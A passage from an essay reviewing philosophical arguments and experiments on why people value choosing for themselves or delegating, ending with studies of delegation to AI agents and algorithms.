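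In 2010, Keith Chen and Jane Risen pointed out that the ratings could move apart even if nobody's preferences had changed. Suppose the tenant rates both Park Road and Station Road at 7 out of 10, but her ratings are rough and she really likes Park Road slightly more. She will probably choose Park Road and rate it higher the second time. Her choice has revealed a difference that her first ratings missed. Researchers can correct for this by comparing her with people who rate the flats twice before they choose. A 2021 meta-analysis by Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman covered experiments that avoid the problem and still found a moderate effect of about 0.4 standard deviations.

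People can also value something more because they made it. Michael Norton, Daniel Mochon and Dan Ariely named this the IKEA effect in 2012. In one experiment, people who had assembled a plain storage box bid 78 cents for it, while others bid 48 cents for an identical ready-made box. The effect disappeared when people took apart what they had built or didn't finish it.

Both effects could make the tenant happier in a flat she found herself. If she foresees this, she has a reason to search for one herself, and an economist could count her extra enjoyment as a better result. But neither effect easily explains why people pay to choose when the result is money. A bonus of 8 euros buys the same things whoever earned it, and Lübbecke and Schnedler's students received nothing else they could have grown fond of.

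The students had, however, put work into their solutions. Lübbecke and Schnedler suggest that a student's effort loses its meaning when someone else's solution replaces hers, and that rejecting help restores that meaning. Similarly, the builders no longer valued their work once they had taken it apart. If students paid because they were attached to their own work, that attachment is a reason they wanted authorship rather than a separate motive.

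## Reasons to choose for oneself and reasons to let another choose

A tenant may pay to pick her own flat without having a good reason to. Experimenters can find out how much she would pay, but not whether choosing is worth that price. Applying Broome's rule requires knowing whether it is, because the rule allows an outcome to be split only for a good reason. Philosophers have proposed several reasons for choosing for oneself, and also reasons for wanting someone else to choose.

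### Scanlon's three values

In *The Significance of Choice*, the moral philosopher T. M. Scanlon (1986) distinguishes three reasons for wanting what happens to depend on one's own choice. One is instrumental. A diner wants food he will like, and he is more likely to get it if he chooses from the menu himself. The instrumental value of choosing falls if he is drunk or wants to impress his companions with his French. It is negative if they know the cuisine and he doesn't, because he would eat better if they ordered for him.

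Choosing can also show something about the person who chooses. Scanlon wants to choose his wife's anniversary present himself, although she would be more likely to like one she chose. The present means more if it reflects his feelings, his memory of her tastes and the trouble he took. He calls this demonstrative value, and renames it representative value in his 1998 book *What We Owe to Each Other*. This value also explains why he wants to furnish his own flat and write his own lectures, even if a decorator or a talented graduate student would do it better. Choosing has negative value of this kind when he would rather not reveal anything. If a friend and a stranger apply for the same job, he may want somebody else to decide, so that the result doesn't show how he weighs loyalty against merit.

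Finally, choosing can have symbolic value. If normally only incompetent people are denied a choice, someone who is denied it may conclude that others think her incompetent. Scanlon might order his own dinner and eat worse rather than admit in public how little he knows about food.

Walker, in *Value of choice*, applies this last idea to medicine. A patient may not care which of two similar antibiotics she takes, but still mind if her doctor lets other patients choose and not her. Walker points out that she values the opportunity to choose here, so nobody has belittled her if the doctor offers her the choice and she hands it back or asks her daughter to decide. The choice has no symbolic value when not having it conveys nothing about her, for example when doctors refuse everyone a treatment that doesn't work.

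Demonstrative and symbolic value both count towards the intrinsic value of choosing, because they remain when the choice makes no difference to the result. Suppose the assistant would find a flat worth 10 euros a month more to the tenant than any she would find herself. Choosing then has an instrumental value of minus 10 euros. If it is worth 15 euros to her that her home reflects her own taste, and nobody would think less of her for using an assistant, she has reason to pay up to 5 euros to choose. But if she wrongly believes that the assistant is no better than she is at finding a flat, she will be willing to pay 15. Scanlon takes the value of a choice to a person to be what she should assign to it, given her values and how well she is likely to choose. That value is 5 euros here, but an experiment measuring her willingness to pay would find 15.

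Lawmakers can't work out this figure for each person, so Scanlon thinks that moral arguments rely on rough standard values. We assume, for instance, that people need to choose whom they live with much more than they need to choose what others wear, though some would disagree. He also uses the three values to explain when a law may restrict people's choices for their own good. Such a law is easiest to justify if people risk a very serious loss, choose badly under the circumstances and express little of themselves by choosing, and if the mistake is so common that the law doesn't single anyone out as inferior. Scanlon thinks that he loses almost nothing under seat-belt laws, but he knows that other drivers regard them as a real loss.

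Scanlon himself raises the serious objection that choosing seems to matter even where nobody has much reason to want the choice. He imagines town officials who must dig up and move hazardous waste. They put up fences and warning signs, but some dangerous chemicals will escape. Suppose someone climbs the fence out of curiosity and damages her lungs. She would rather have had no waste in the town than a chance to avoid it. Yet most people would say she has less to complain about than a neighbour whom nobody warned. Voorhoeve (2007), in *Scanlon on substantive responsibility*, describes a similar common judgement, that we should prioritise preventing harms that people can't avoid by choosing well.

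Part of Scanlon's answer is that we notice the person's choice because it comes last, and overlook the fences and warnings that had to be in place before it could count against her. That may be right, but many people would still think it matters that she climbed the fence. If it does, choosing can put the chooser at a disadvantage. A tenant who picks her own flat has less reason to complain when the boiler breaks than one whose assistant picked it.

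### The costs of having a choice

In 1982 the philosopher Gerald Dworkin published an article asking whether more choice is always better than less. According to Green (2012), in *Dworkin on choice*, John Rawls argued that people who don't yet know their own aims should want the most extensive liberty they can share with others, because they could always decline to use the liberties they didn't want. Dworkin replied that everyone else would have those liberties too. For example, someone who would never pollute a river can still object to other people having the liberty to pollute it.

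Even options that affect nobody else have drawbacks. Schmidt (2025), in *Do we have too much choice?*, draws two from Dworkin's article. Deciding takes time and effort, and people who choose must accept responsibility for the outcome, which can be a burden if things go badly.

Options can also expose people to pressure. The philosopher J. David Velleman explains this in *Against the Right to Die*, drawing on Dworkin and on Thomas Schelling's work on bargaining. A night cashier is better off if he can't open the shop's safe, because robbers then have no reason to threaten him. Being able to open it would make him worse off even though he would make the right choice, which is to open the safe if someone points a gun at him.

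The tenant could face a milder version of this. Suppose her brother wants her to live near him in Station Road. If the council assigned flats, he couldn't blame her for living in Mill Street, but if she picks her own, she has to give in or disappoint him. Handing the choice to the assistant helps only if her brother believes she can't influence what it picks. Otherwise he can ask why she didn't tell the assistant to take Station Road.

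An offer can even remove the outcome that someone liked best. In Velleman's example, a person who is invited to dinner can no longer stay home without refusing. She may prefer going to refusing and still wish that nobody had invited her, even though staying home uninvited has the same culmination outcome as staying home after refusing. The host can't solve the problem by first asking whether she would like an invitation, because that question is just as awkward.

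Velleman also describes a teacher whose offer of remedial lessons implies that a student is falling behind. In Scanlon's examples, denying someone a choice suggests that they are incompetent, but here offering the choice does.

Velleman uses these points to argue against a general right to die. Once a hospital offers a patient euthanasia, she can no longer stay alive by default, and she may feel that she has to justify her survival to the relatives who bear the costs of her care. He assumes that patients never choose wrongly, so he isn't trying to protect them from their own mistakes. He also accepts that some patients would rightly welcome the option, but his argument leaves open how to weigh the harm of denying it to them against the harm of making others refuse it.

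Schmidt's main objection to building a general case on Dworkin's examples is that the examples mostly concern one person who is worse off for a while. They don't show that people would be better off over a lifetime with less choice, or that a society should offer less of it. Someone who spends a whole day finding the right jeans can buy the same ones for years, and a student who agonizes over careers may benefit from the decision for decades. The objection doesn't refute Dworkin's own claim, which was only that more choice is not always desirable.

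The research on "choice overload" doesn't support a stronger claim either. Schmidt cites a review by Benjamin Scheibehenne and others of 50 experiments, in which offering more options had an average effect of almost zero, though some experiments found harm and others found a benefit. In a later review, Alexander Chernev and others proposed conditions that make overload more likely, such as a difficult decision or uncertainty about one's own preferences. These experiments varied the number of options, not who chose, so they are evidence about menu value rather than chooser value.

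### Choosing as exercise

John Stuart Mill considered the effort of choosing, which Dworkin counted as a drawback, one of its main benefits. *On Liberty* (1859) gives three reasons not to follow a custom just because it is the custom. The people who established it may have had too little experience, or drawn the wrong lessons from it. Their lessons may be right for most people but not for a particular person. And even if the custom suits him, he gets no practice "either in discerning or in desiring what is best" by following it blindly.

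Only the last reason still applies when the result would be the same either way. Mill thinks that judgement, foresight and self-control, like muscles, grow stronger only through use, and that people use them only when they make a choice. He admits that others might safely guide a person who lacks these abilities through life, but asks what that person would be worth as a human being.

If Mill is right, people can have a reason to choose for themselves without recognizing it. Wall, in *Autonomy and options*, similarly assumes that living autonomously makes people better off in one respect, whatever their attitude to it. So a tenant who would pay 15 euros to avoid picking a flat might still have some reason to pick one herself, which her willingness to pay would not reveal.

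Mill's argument supports making plenty of choices, but not any choice in particular. A tenant who lets the assistant find her flat may spend the evening deciding whether to change careers, which exercises her judgement at least as much. The argument gives people no reason to pick between two equally good lotteries themselves, because there is nothing to judge. Delegating well also takes judgement. Mill concedes that following a custom intelligently is better than following it mechanically, and a tenant who compares several assistants and checks their work does something similar. His argument is much stronger against letting others decide everything, because a person who does so may eventually be unable to tell a good delegate from a bad one.

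### When every option is terrible

Mill wrote about people planning their lives, who can hope for something good. *Tragic Choices* (Botti, Orfali and Iyengar, 2009) examines a decision with no good outcome. It analyses interviews with nine American and ten French parents whose babies had died in intensive care after a decision to limit life support. The American parents had made the decision themselves, while in France the doctors had made it. The researchers contacted the parents two to three months after the death.

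According to Medical Xpress (2009), the parents who had chosen were more confident that the decision was right, but also more distressed. Parents disliked both making the decision and leaving it to the doctors.

Every baby in the study died, so a worse result can't explain the American parents' greater distress. Other differences between the hospitals could, however. French doctors told parents less about the alternatives, which may have left those parents with fewer doubts. The American parents also faced frequent changes of staff. Botti and colleagues add that trust in doctors may vary between countries.

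To exclude such explanations, the researchers asked students at Cornell University to imagine being the parents. They randomly assigned the students to stories in which either the parents or the doctors decided, and kept the other details the same. The students who imagined making the decision were again more distressed. In a last experiment, the doctors described withdrawing treatment as "the only thing to do", and students who imagined choosing then felt better. The students only imagined these decisions, but they reacted much as the parents had.

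Botti and colleagues think that choosing makes people feel that they caused the result, which strengthens whatever they feel about it. This could make the tenant happier in a lovely flat if she chose it herself, and unhappier in a damp one. But Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues point to several studies in which a sense of control reduced people's stress about things they didn't want to happen. Control may comfort people mainly when they can still hope to avoid the worst.

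The study shows that what people prefer can differ greatly from what is best for their well-being. The parents who chose suffered more, yet those who had not chosen resented not having chosen. This isn't quite choice aversion, since nobody gave up anything to avoid deciding. Velleman's point about invitations may explain some of the ambivalence. The American parents might have been best off if their doctors had never presented the matter as a choice, but once it was a choice, they wanted to make it themselves.

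Sen's example of Dr Chang shows that someone can know which result is better and still not want to bring it about. She has one dose of a medicine and two dying children who need it. Suppose the medicine has a 91 per cent chance of saving one child and a 90 per cent chance of saving the other. If asked which child should get it, she might name the first, but she may be reluctant to let the second die over a single percentage point. If she tosses a coin instead, the chance of saving a child is ½ × 91 + ½ × 90 = 90.5 per cent, so she gives up half a percentage point to avoid deciding.

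She might toss the coin because it is fair to both children, as the mother did with her treat. In that case she wouldn't be satisfied if a colleague picked a child instead. If the colleague's choice would relieve her as much as the coin toss, she wants to avoid the responsibility. Fairness is the better reason, since the toss gives the second child a real chance of living. When she only wants to avoid responsibility, she gains relief and the children suffer for it.

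### Blame and coins

People may also delegate because others will blame whoever makes the choice. Björn Bartling and Urs Fischbacher studied this in an experiment published in 2012. In groups of four, one player could give everybody 5 points, or give 9 points each to herself and a second player and 1 point each to the other two. She could also let the second player choose instead. Afterwards, the two players with no say could pay to reduce the others' earnings.

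When the first player chose the unequal division herself, the other two players mainly punished her. When she delegated and the second player chose it, they mainly punished him, although she could easily have guessed what he would do with 9 points at stake. First players were also much more likely to delegate when the other two could punish them.

A player who delegates for this reason wants to keep her 9 points, so her motive is instrumental, like that of a garden-party guest who worries about her reputation. Bartling and Fischbacher's experiment therefore explains some delegation without assuming that people dislike choosing in itself. It also suggests that the value of delegating depends on whether other people are willing to blame the delegate.

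Agranov and Ortoleva found that some people will pay to have a coin decide for them, even though a coin can't be blamed for the choice. Their participants also answered some questions three times in a row, knowing that the questions were identical. Most changed their answers at least once, mainly where neither option was clearly better. They seem to have been randomizing on purpose.

Nadja Dwenger, Dorothea Kübler and Georg Weizsäcker also found that many people would let chance decide between results they could have chosen outright, including about half of the participants in some experiments. They explain this by an aversion to responsibility, and they found a similar pattern in German university applications, where much more is at stake. But people might equally do this to hedge when they are unsure what they prefer. Some people would also rather have another person choose for them, and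 more than a quarter of participants in Freundt and colleagues' main experiment would pay for this.

### Choices made by one's mother

People may also be glad to leave a choice to someone they are close to. In 1999 Sheena Iyengar, who later helped study the bereaved parents, and Mark Lepper published an experiment with children aged seven to nine in San Francisco. About half were Anglo-American, and the others came from Chinese or Japanese families. The children solved anagrams. Some picked the topic themselves, some were told that the experimenter had picked it, and some were told that their mother had. The mothers had not actually picked anything, and the researchers gave the children in that last group topics that other children had chosen.

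The Anglo-American children solved the most anagrams when they picked the topic themselves, and far fewer when anyone else picked it. The Asian-American children solved the most when they thought their mothers had picked it, and the fewest when the experimenter had. Their performance therefore depended on which other person chose, as well as on whether they chose themselves.

Iyengar and Lepper found a similar pattern in a second experiment, in which classmates took the place of mothers and the children played a mathematics game on a computer. In a 2008 study of Chinese children in Hong Kong, Xue-hua Bao and Shui-fong Lam found that having a choice made less difference to the children's motivation when they felt close to the adult who chose for them. Closeness may therefore explain part of the apparent difference between cultures.

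These experiments measured how well or how eagerly children worked, not which arrangement they preferred. A girl might work hard out of duty on a topic her mother chose and still wish she had picked one herself. Even so, the results are a problem for Scanlon's standard values. In communities where families normally make decisions together, a child or a patient may see nothing demeaning in having a relative choose, and insisting that she decide alone could cut her off from people she relies on.

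### Choosing not to choose

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who worked with Bobadilla-Suarez on the experiment with coloured shapes, argues from cases like these in *Choosing Not to Choose* (the title of a 2014 article and a 2015 book) that people can exercise their autonomy by leaving a decision to someone else. They may be busy, lack the necessary knowledge, or find the decision unpleasant. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues describe choosing as "a kind of hedonic tax" for people in this last group.

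Sunstein argues that if we respect people's judgement about how to run their lives, we should also respect their judgement about which decisions deserve their attention. An official who forces someone to choose a pension plan when she would rather accept the standard one is being paternalistic, because he is overriding her judgement for her own good, even though he gives her more choices to make. Similarly, a taxi driver does not promote his passenger's autonomy by refusing to set off until she has picked a route.

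Walker reaches a compatible conclusion about patients. If what matters to a patient is that her doctor treats her as competent, a real offer to let her choose is enough, and she loses nothing by declining it. A doctor who made her choose anyway, perhaps believing that a good life requires people to make their own decisions, would be ignoring her decision not to choose.

The argument applies only when someone has decided to delegate. A worker who never opens the letter about her pension ends up with the standard plan, but she may not have known she had a choice. Sunstein recognizes that people often stick with a default through inertia, so an observer can't treat their silence as a decision. He also accepts that it can be better to make people choose when they need to learn from choosing, when their needs differ widely, or when whoever sets the default is ignorant or untrustworthy.

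Asking people whether they want to choose can itself burden them. Velleman's host faces this problem with the invitation, as does a doctor who asks parents whether they want to decide about life support. Parents who say no have still made a decision, and may later blame themselves for it. Scanlon notes that people can differ in how much they value "having the choice whether to have the choice", just as they do with the choice itself, so at some point somebody has to decide for them how much to ask.

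Autonomy also limits how many decisions a person may hand over to others. Mill argued that people should not be free to sell themselves into slavery, because they would be using their freedom to abolish it. Renting a flat through an assistant is very different from slavery, but a tenant who can dismiss the assistant keeps more control than one who has permanently given up all decisions about where she lives. Sunstein's argument is most convincing when people can take back the power to decide.

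Someone who freely chooses to delegate a decision can still lose some of the value of choosing. Scanlon could decide, for good reasons, to have an assistant buy his wife's anniversary present. He would have exercised his autonomy, and nobody would have treated him as incompetent. His wife might even like the present better, but she would learn nothing from it about what he thought she would like.

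## Experiments in which the other chooser is a machine

If the tenant's assistant is a computer program, some of her reasons for picking her own flat may no longer apply. A program has no will to impose on her, and it won't think less of her for needing help. But she still hasn't found the flat herself. Earlier experiments with simple devices had mixed results. People in France and Japan gave up about as much or more to keep a decision from a program as from a person, while Freundt and colleagues' participants paid only half as much to avoid a coin as to avoid a person.

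Most researchers who study AI delegates want to know whether people use AI as much as they should. Their results are evidence about the intrinsic value of choosing only if the delegate would have produced the same outcome as the person.

### Random devices and imperfect forecasters

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the split. If she rejects it, neither gets anything. Proposers typically offer 30 to 40 per cent, and responders usually turn down offers of less than a quarter. Blount (1995), in *When Social Outcomes Aren't Fair*, found that responders accepted worse splits from a random device than from a person who stood to gain from them.

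In this comparison, the responder chooses between the same two results whether the offer comes from a person or a device. If the offer is 2 dollars out of 10, she can take 2 dollars and leave 8 for the other player, or leave both with nothing. If she accepts this offer from the device but rejects it from a person, her preference between the two results is chooser-dependent. However, Blount's responders were reacting to an offer and never had to give up a decision of their own. They might have paid as much to stop the device from deciding for them as to stop a person. The device also had nothing to gain, so people may be less forgiving towards a program that bargains on a landlord's behalf.

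Twenty years later, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, described people who seemed to prefer human choosers. Forecasters often chose a human's predictions over a statistical algorithm's, although such algorithms predict more accurately. They were especially reluctant to use the algorithm after watching it work, even if they had seen it beat the human, because they lost confidence in it faster than in a person who made the same mistake. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, reported instead that people prefer algorithmic to human judgment. In both cases, the forecasts could differ in quality, so people may have cared only about accuracy.

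Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey also tested a remedy in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016; final version 2018). Participants earned money for accurate forecasts and could use either their own or those of an imperfect algorithm built by experts. They were considerably more likely to use the algorithm when they could adjust its forecasts, and they performed better as a result. They preferred an adjustable algorithm even when they could change its forecasts only slightly.

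A small adjustment can't correct a large mistake, which suggests that people wanted a part in making the forecast and not just a more accurate one. But the adjustments did change the forecasts, so the outcome wasn't held constant. Someone who thinks she can spot the algorithm's errors has an instrumental reason to want even a small correction. An experimenter could test whether people value adjusting for its own sake by offering them an adjustment that doesn't affect their pay.

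### Delegating to an AI and to a person

Someone who keeps a decision instead of giving it to an algorithm may be rejecting the algorithm, or may not want to delegate to anyone. To separate these explanations, Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf (2025), in *Delegating in the Age of AI*, measured each participant's willingness to delegate to an AI agent and, separately, to a human agent. They ran two laboratory experiments with money at stake. In one, participants made hiring decisions, which require judging people, and in the other they made forecasts, which are more analytical. The experiments also differed in the kind and number of decisions.

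Participants delegated too little to both the AI and the human agent, even when they knew that the agents performed better than they did. They were more willing to delegate to the AI. Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf conclude that apparent algorithm aversion may come less from distrust of AI than from a general preference for making one's own decisions. If so, a company that wants its staff to use an algorithm should address their concerns about control as well as trying to win their trust.

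The comparison between agents is good evidence against a special dislike of AI. If people had disliked machines as such, they should have delegated less to the AI. Differences between groups can't explain the result, because the same people judged both agents.

The agents' results were better than the participants' own, which makes it harder to show that people kept decisions because they valued autonomy. Suppose a participant's own decisions would earn her 100 points on average and either agent's would earn her 110. If she believes these figures and still decides for herself, deciding must be worth at least 10 points to her. But if she thinks she would earn 112, perhaps because she considers herself better than the typical participant, she will keep the decision even if deciding has no intrinsic value. Telling her that the agents usually do better may not change her mind about herself. Such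 overconfidence would make her delegate too little to both agents, just as a taste for autonomy would.

*Human Trust in AI* (Irlenbusch, 2026), a survey of economic experiments, describes one by Dargnies and others in which managers often refused to leave hiring to a more efficient algorithm because they overestimated their own ability to recruit. They delegated more once they received feedback on their own errors. If they had refused only because they wanted to make the decision themselves, the feedback should have made no difference.

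Irlenbusch adds that people who must answer for a result may reasonably hesitate to hand it to a system they don't fully control. Even so, he takes Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf's work to show that control has a value independent of expected performance, which is a stronger conclusion than the comparison between agents supports.

In an earlier experiment, *Measuring preferences for algorithms* (2024), Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf varied how much money people received for ceding control to an algorithm. According to Irlenbusch, information about performance made people rely on the algorithm more but rarely removed their desire for control. Varying the payment measures people's reluctance to delegate in money, much like a control premium, but the measure also includes the effect of any mistaken beliefs they have about their own accuracy. Owens and colleagues addressed this by asking participants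 for their estimates before offering them bets, and the same step would work with an AI agent.

A preference for autonomy also can't explain why participants favoured the AI over the human, since they gave up the decision in either case. Perhaps they thought the AI would perform better, or disliked having another person decide for them. A preference for autonomy also doesn't explain why people lose confidence faster in an algorithm than in a person who makes the same mistake. Algorithm aversion in that original sense concerns how people judge machines, and it may be real even if most refusals to delegate have another cause.

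### Trust, responsibility and moral choices

Candrian and Scherer (2022), in *Rise of the machines*, found that people would rather delegate to an AI than to a person, especially when the decision involved losses. They attribute this to social risk. Delegating to either one can turn out badly, but only a person can betray the delegator's trust. In their third study, explaining how the delegate would decide made people more willing to delegate to a human but not to an AI. This would make sense if the explanation mainly reassured people about the human's motives.

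The two delegates could choose differently, so the outcome was not fixed. People who expected the AI to choose better would also have preferred it, so we can't tell how much of the preference would remain if both delegates were certain to make the same choice. Meemann's experiment in Hamburg partly supports the explanation, since her participants paid more to avoid another person than to avoid chance, but only when they faced losses.

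People may also delegate to a machine to avoid responsibility. Hüholt and Szech (2026), in *Trusting machines with morality*, tested this with 5,639 people in two experiments. Participants chose between two donations to highly rated charities. One was 5 dollars for a mosquito net for one child, and the other was 7 dollars for vitamin A for seven children. The net was the default. The researchers carried out one in ten of the decisions. Participants could leave the choice to a delegate, which was an AI for some and another participant for the rest. Those who delegated would never learn which charity received the money.

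| Share who delegated | To an AI | To another participant |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, mostly students | 17% | 7% |
| Second experiment, general public | 28% | 18% |
| Second experiment, real donations only | 30% | 16% |
| Second experiment, hypothetical donations only | 26% | 21% |

Most people decided for themselves, but those who could delegate to an AI were more likely to do so than those who could delegate to another participant. When the donation was real and there was more responsibility to avoid, delegation to the AI rose slightly. Delegation to another participant fell, which Hüholt and Szech had not expected. If people only wanted to avoid responsibility, delegation to both should have risen.

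Hüholt and Szech suggest that people find it easier to shift responsibility to an AI because they can persuade themselves that it will choose well. Participants with an AI delegate rated AI's ability to make such decisions at 2.81 out of 5 when the donation was real and 2.63 when it was hypothetical. Those with a human delegate rated it at 2.47 in both cases. The researchers assigned people to these conditions at random, so the higher rating looks like a convenient belief, though the difference is small.

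Participants didn't expect the same outcome from the AI as from a person. In the first experiment, 44 per cent of those who delegated to the AI explained that it would make a better decision, compared with 4 per cent of those who delegated to a person. The researchers had trained the AI, a neural network, on the choices of participants who had decided for themselves, so that it would choose much as people did, but participants didn't know this. We therefore can't conclude that they would rather have an AI than a person make the same choice. Hüholt and Szech could come close to testing this by telling participants how the network worked.

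Some participants in the first experiment had to decide which of two donation vouchers to destroy. They did not delegate significantly more or less often than the others. Candrian and Scherer found a stronger preference for AI when people faced losses, but in this experiment the charities bore the loss.

Delegating can also change what people are willing to do. NYU Engelberg Center's *Strategic delegation of moral decisions to AI* describes an experiment in which participants divided 10 dollars between themselves and someone else, and could involve ChatGPT in the decision. ChatGPT carried out the transfer by sending the recipient a payment code. About 35 per cent of participants involved it, even though this took much longer, and they gave significantly less than those who didn't. To study the effect of the AI's apparent responsibility, the researchers ran a control condition with the same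 procedure but an ordinary computer program in place of ChatGPT. They were measuring the outcome, so they didn't hold it constant. People who chose to involve ChatGPT may also have been less generous to begin with, so the lower transfers alone don't show that delegating made them selfish.

Sometimes a person can only choose who decides for her. In *Ruled by robots* (2024), a human or an AI redistributed the earnings from three tasks between two players. Live Science's *Would you prefer AI to make major life decisions for you?* reports that people preferred the AI to decide but were happier with human decisions. The human and the AI could divide the money differently, so people may have been reacting to the divisions rather than to who made them. As with the bereaved parents, people's preferences beforehand are a poor guide to how they will feel afterwards.

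### Keeping the final say

*Beyond algorithm aversion* (Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen, 2025) varied control and results separately in three experiments. In the first, participants imagined investing a tenth of their income through either an algorithm or a human expert. Each option would either invest automatically or recommend an investment that the participant could refuse, with a promised return of either 3 or 21 per cent. Participants saw both descriptions side by side and marked their preference on a seven-point scale. In the second experiment they invested a real pound, and in the third they imagined letting an algorithm or an expert find them a date, with a match accuracy of 75 or 95 per cent. The three samples total 631 people, although the abstract gives 841.

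The table shows how far preferences moved towards an agent, in points on the scale, when it offered a better result or the final say:

| What the agent offered | Imagined investment | Real investment | Imagined date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm, better result | 2.4 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| Algorithm, final say | 0.5 | Not significant | 1.7 |
| Human, better result | 2.1 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| Human, final say | 0.7 | Not significant | 1.7 |

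Whether the agent was a human or a machine mattered little. Participants had no significant preference when investing and slightly preferred the human for dating. They cared mainly about the return when investing, but more about having the final say when dating. Schaap and colleagues conclude that people weigh control against results, and that the weight they give each depends on what is at stake.

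This design comes closer to holding the outcome constant because it includes agents with the same promised return that give people different amounts of control. But having the final say can itself improve the outcome. If one match in four is wrong, a person who can refuse a match may avoid a bad evening, so she has an instrumental reason to want control. She has less to gain from refusing when an expert invests a pound for her over a few minutes.

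The improvements also differ in size. A return of 21 per cent is seven times a return of 3 per cent, while 95 per cent accuracy is only about a quarter better than 75 per cent. People might care more about results in dating if an agent offered a comparable improvement. The experiments therefore don't show that choosing has intrinsic value in love and none in finance. Participants also couldn't choose an investment or a date without an agent, so the experiments measured how much they valued a veto, rather than what they would give up to make the whole decision themselves.

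### The same work with a different label

Other researchers have kept a product the same and changed only what people knew about its origin. In an experiment by Friedrichsen and others that Irlenbusch summarizes, listeners who didn't know where the music came from valued AI-generated pieces as much as human-made ones. When they learned that an AI had made a piece, they appreciated it much less and would pay much less for it.

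The sound was the same in both cases, so quality can't explain the drop. This is better evidence that people can care about a machine's role even when the result is unchanged than most delegation experiments provide. But the machine had composed the music, and listeners might not mind an AI that only picked a human recording for them. Listeners also compared the AI with another person, not with themselves.

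The effect doesn't seem to be general. Irlenbusch also describes art auctions in which Lane and others found that people would pay almost the same on average for AI-generated and human-made pieces. Like the average payment in Freundt and colleagues' experiment, this average combined two opposed groups. When they knew a work's origin, people who liked technology paid extra for AI art, while people hostile to AI preferred human work.

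### Algorithms that imitate or predict a person

An AI delegate could learn what someone would have chosen and then choose it for her. This would leave her freedom intact by Neri and Rommeswinkel's definition. Lara Suraci, Robin Cubitt and Chris Starmer have studied such a delegate with a colleague at TWI, a Swiss economics institute.

Participants chose between lotteries and could delegate to one of two algorithms. One always picked the lottery with the highest average payoff, and most people were happy to use it from the start. The other was designed to pick what a person's earlier choices suggested she would pick, while avoiding clearly bad choices, and noticeably fewer people delegated to it.

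Standard theory predicts the reverse for anyone who dislikes risk. Such a person might find an even chance of 100 euros or nothing as good as a sure 25. If the alternative is a sure 40 euros, the algorithm that maximizes the average payoff will still choose the gamble, because it pays 50 on average. She values the gamble at only 25, so this choice costs her 15 euros. An algorithm that had learned her tastes would take the 40.

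People may see their own caution as a mistake and want a machine to correct it. They may also doubt that an algorithm can learn their tastes from a few choices, whereas anyone can check which lottery pays more on average. Or they may see little point in delegating to something that only does what they would have done, especially if they enjoy choosing. Participants mostly stuck with their decision about whether to delegate. They were more likely to abandon the algorithm after a lottery paid nothing, but only if the algorithm imitated them. The researchers rule out dissatisfaction with the algorithms' choices as the main reason for the difference.

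The end result was not constant, because the two algorithms could pick different lotteries and neither was certain to match the participant's choice. The experiment therefore does not show that people dislike a machine that reproduces their choices. To test that, the researchers could ask a participant to choose, then show her that the algorithm has made the same choice and offer her a small payment to let its choice count instead of her own. This would resemble Lübbecke and Schnedler's puzzle experiment, in which the student's solution and the one supplied were identical.

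People don't always delegate to an algorithm that maximizes their average payoff, either. In *Algorithm Aversion as an obstacle in the establishment of robo advisors*, Filiz, Judek and colleagues gave participants diversification tasks that they could do themselves or leave to an automated financial adviser. Participants used the adviser in only about 40 per cent of cases, although it always made the decision with the highest expected payoff. They could do worse by deciding for themselves, so this experiment didn't hold the payoff constant either. Some may have valued deciding, while others may have thought they didn't need help.

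An algorithm can also predict a choice without making it. Gorny, Groos and Strobel (2024), in *Do Personalized AI Predictions Change Subsequent Decision-Outcomes?*, trained an AI on earlier decisions about how to divide money with another person, then told some new participants what the AI predicted they would do. These participants gave less than those who received no prediction. For others, a previous participant decided whether they would see the prediction. Giving fell most when that person deliberately withheld it.

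Gorny and colleagues studied reactance, a hostile response to a perceived loss of freedom. People who feel that a prediction threatens their freedom may try to prove it wrong. Participants could often do this by giving more, but giving less left them with more money, so some may have used the prediction as an excuse to give less. The strong response to a withheld prediction is harder to explain this way, and suggests that participants resented the overseer at least as much as the AI.

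Nobody in this experiment gave up a decision, and the amount given, which was the outcome, changed, so the experiment can't measure what people would pay to keep a choice from an AI. But it shows a difficulty for any test with an algorithm that imitates people, since telling a participant what the algorithm predicts she will choose may change her choice.

### AI agents that invest, shop and book

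Outside the laboratory, people can increasingly delegate whole tasks to an AI, and automated financial advisers were an early case. *On the Benefits of Robo-Advice in Financial Markets* (Lambrecht, Oechssler and Weidenholzer, 2026) reports a ten-week experiment in which some investors received automated advice, others had an automated adviser that carried out its recommendations by default, and the rest invested on their own. This design is good for comparing the portfolios that each arrangement produces. But because the portfolios could differ and the investors didn't choose their arrangement, their returns don't measure what they would have given up to decide for themselves.

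Keeping control of a decision can also improve the result. Irlenbusch reports that Bianchi and Brière found automated advice most effective when investors were free to ignore it, because this freedom kept them engaged. Control has instrumental value here, so an investor who insists on it may be giving up nothing, even if the adviser picks better investments than she does.

People also learn from experience with an AI agent. RC Trust's *When cooperation is handed to an algorithm* describes Terrucha's experiments on cooperation, in which participants were more likely to delegate again when delegating had earned them more money, and less likely when playing for themselves had. It concludes that delegation isn't simply a stable preference for or against AI. But because delegating and playing earned different amounts, the experiments don't show that deciding has no value in itself. For example,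 a tenant who would pay 15 euros to choose her own flat will still delegate if she learns that the assistant's flats are worth 50 euros more to her.

*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) reports a survey from November 2026 that covers a wider range of everyday tasks. In it, 289 American adults who had used AI before considered scenarios drawn from 45 possible uses of AI agents in nine areas of life. They wanted more automation when they trusted the agent, had used AI for that task before, or expected to save money, and less when they thought automation would make their lives less fulfilling. In their own words, they often favoured letting the agent do much of the work while they stayed involved, supervised it or kept the final authority.

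The answers about fulfilment are the closest this survey comes to measuring procedural utility, but enjoying an activity is different from valuing the right to decide. Someone who finds planning a holiday fulfilling may enjoy comparing trains and reading about hotels without caring who makes the final choice. Another person might gladly leave all of that to the agent but still insist on choosing the hotel.

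The respondents were also only saying what they would want, with no money or actual result at stake, and the survey didn't ask them to assume that the agent would choose exactly what they would have chosen. A tenant who said that an AI agent could read the listings and arrange the viewings, but not sign the lease, might want to pick her home herself, or she might fear that the agent would rent her a damp one.

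## Whether an AI's selection can be the same outcome as one's own

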